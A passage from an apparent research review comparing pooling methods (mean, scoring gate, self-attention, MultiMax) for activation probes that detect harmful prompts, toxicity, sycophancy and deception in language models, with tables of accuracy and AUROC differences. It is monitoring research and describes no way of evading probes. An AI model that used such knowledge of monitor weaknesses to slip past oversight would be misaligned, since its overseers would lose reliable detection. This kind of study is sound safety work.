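| Direct pooling | 2,000–3,000 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Scoring gate | About 100,000 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 80.9 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Self-attention | 26–35 million | 84.5 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 88.6 | 72.9 |

The order was the same in every column, and the gains were far larger than the roughly one point that Oldfield and colleagues gained from nonlinear classifiers on harmful prompts. But the study always changed token pooling and layer pooling together, so it does not show how much of the gain came from selecting tokens.

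The gate's formula suggests that much of its gain may come from weighting layers. The tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a harmful passage of ten tokens can get at most 6.9% of the weight, compared with 1% under the mean. One layer out of 29, counting the embeddings, can get as much as 21%. The gate can favour a useful layer quite strongly but offers only limited protection against dilution. Testing learned layer weights with a plain mean over tokens would have separated the two effects.

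Besides pooling tokens, self-attention computes new vectors from combinations of them, so its gain over the gate could come from selecting tokens better, combining evidence across them, or having hundreds of times as many parameters.

These results also qualify the argument about rare positives. If about 7% of ToxicChat's training prompts are toxic, as in its test set, it has roughly 350 toxic training prompts. Positives were about as rare as in Bakker and Louizos's data, but learned pooling still did better, possibly because there were several times as many positives. The number of positive examples may matter more than their share of the training set.

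### Text length and new sources

Probes that use more than the last token are not always more accurate, even on long texts. Zhang and colleagues compared MultiMax with an MLP on the last token for two tasks on the same reasoning traces, typically 1,000 to 6,000 tokens long. MultiMax's accuracy was 7.0 to 12.5 percentage points higher at detecting whether the model had explored several hypotheses in parallel. For detecting repetitive reasoning, the difference ranged from −2.0 to +1.0 points across four models, within the noise of a 200-text test set. A probe can probably detect repetition from the last token of a trace, but not how the model organised its reasoning earlier.

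On prompts in several languages, MultiMax was 1.8 to 7.2 points better at detecting unsafe requests, although most of those prompts had fewer than 50 tokens. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pooling, because MultiMax again read a middle layer while the MLP read the last one.

The next table shows the differences in score between attention pooling and mean pooling from the two studies that used a linear readout with both and published their scores. The first four rows come from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* and the last three from Guan and colleagues. For the two deception sets, the length is that of a single published example.

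| Test texts | Length in tokens | Positive training texts | Attention minus mean, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies | 11 | 1,368 | +0.036 |
| Deception: AI Liar | 32 | About 245 | +0.015 |
| Deception: Roleplaying | 83 | About 245 | −0.049 |
| High-stakes conversations | 276 | Up to 1,500 | −0.019 |
| Harmful responses, Qwen2.5-32B | About 440 | 10,000 | −0.017 |
| Harmful responses, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Not reported | 10,000 | +0.091 |
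| Harmful responses, Qwen3-4B | Not reported | 10,000 | −0.062 |

Whether attention beats the mean seems to depend more on how closely the test texts resemble the training texts than on text length or the number of positives. Attention won on the shortest texts, where a plain average should do least harm, and both its largest gain and its largest loss came with 10,000 positives. The sycophancy and AI Liar tests keep the format of their training data, so the learned query still gives weight to the tokens that carry the evidence. The roleplaying and high-stakes conversations differ in format from their training data, and attention lost on both. The last three rows are harder to interpret because attention had much less training than the mean.

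Learned pooling can also have an advantage when the training and test data differ. When Meyoyan and Del Corro tested on ToxicChat after training on WildGuardMix instead of ToxicChat, the drop in F1 was smaller with more flexible pooling, falling from 20.2 points with direct pooling to 15.7 with the gate and 11.6 with self-attention.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern with MultiMax, which takes hard maxima over an MLP's outputs instead of learning token weights. On Qwen3.5-9B, MultiMax classified 80.5% of the multilingual safety prompts correctly, compared with 74.1% for the last-token MLP. When they applied both probes to WildGuardMix without further training, each scored 69.0%. The training data may partly explain the contrast between the two studies. Meyoyan and Del Corro trained on nearly nine times as many prompts, from a collection that mixes direct requests with jailbreaks,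 so their probes had more varied examples for learning which tokens and layers to use.
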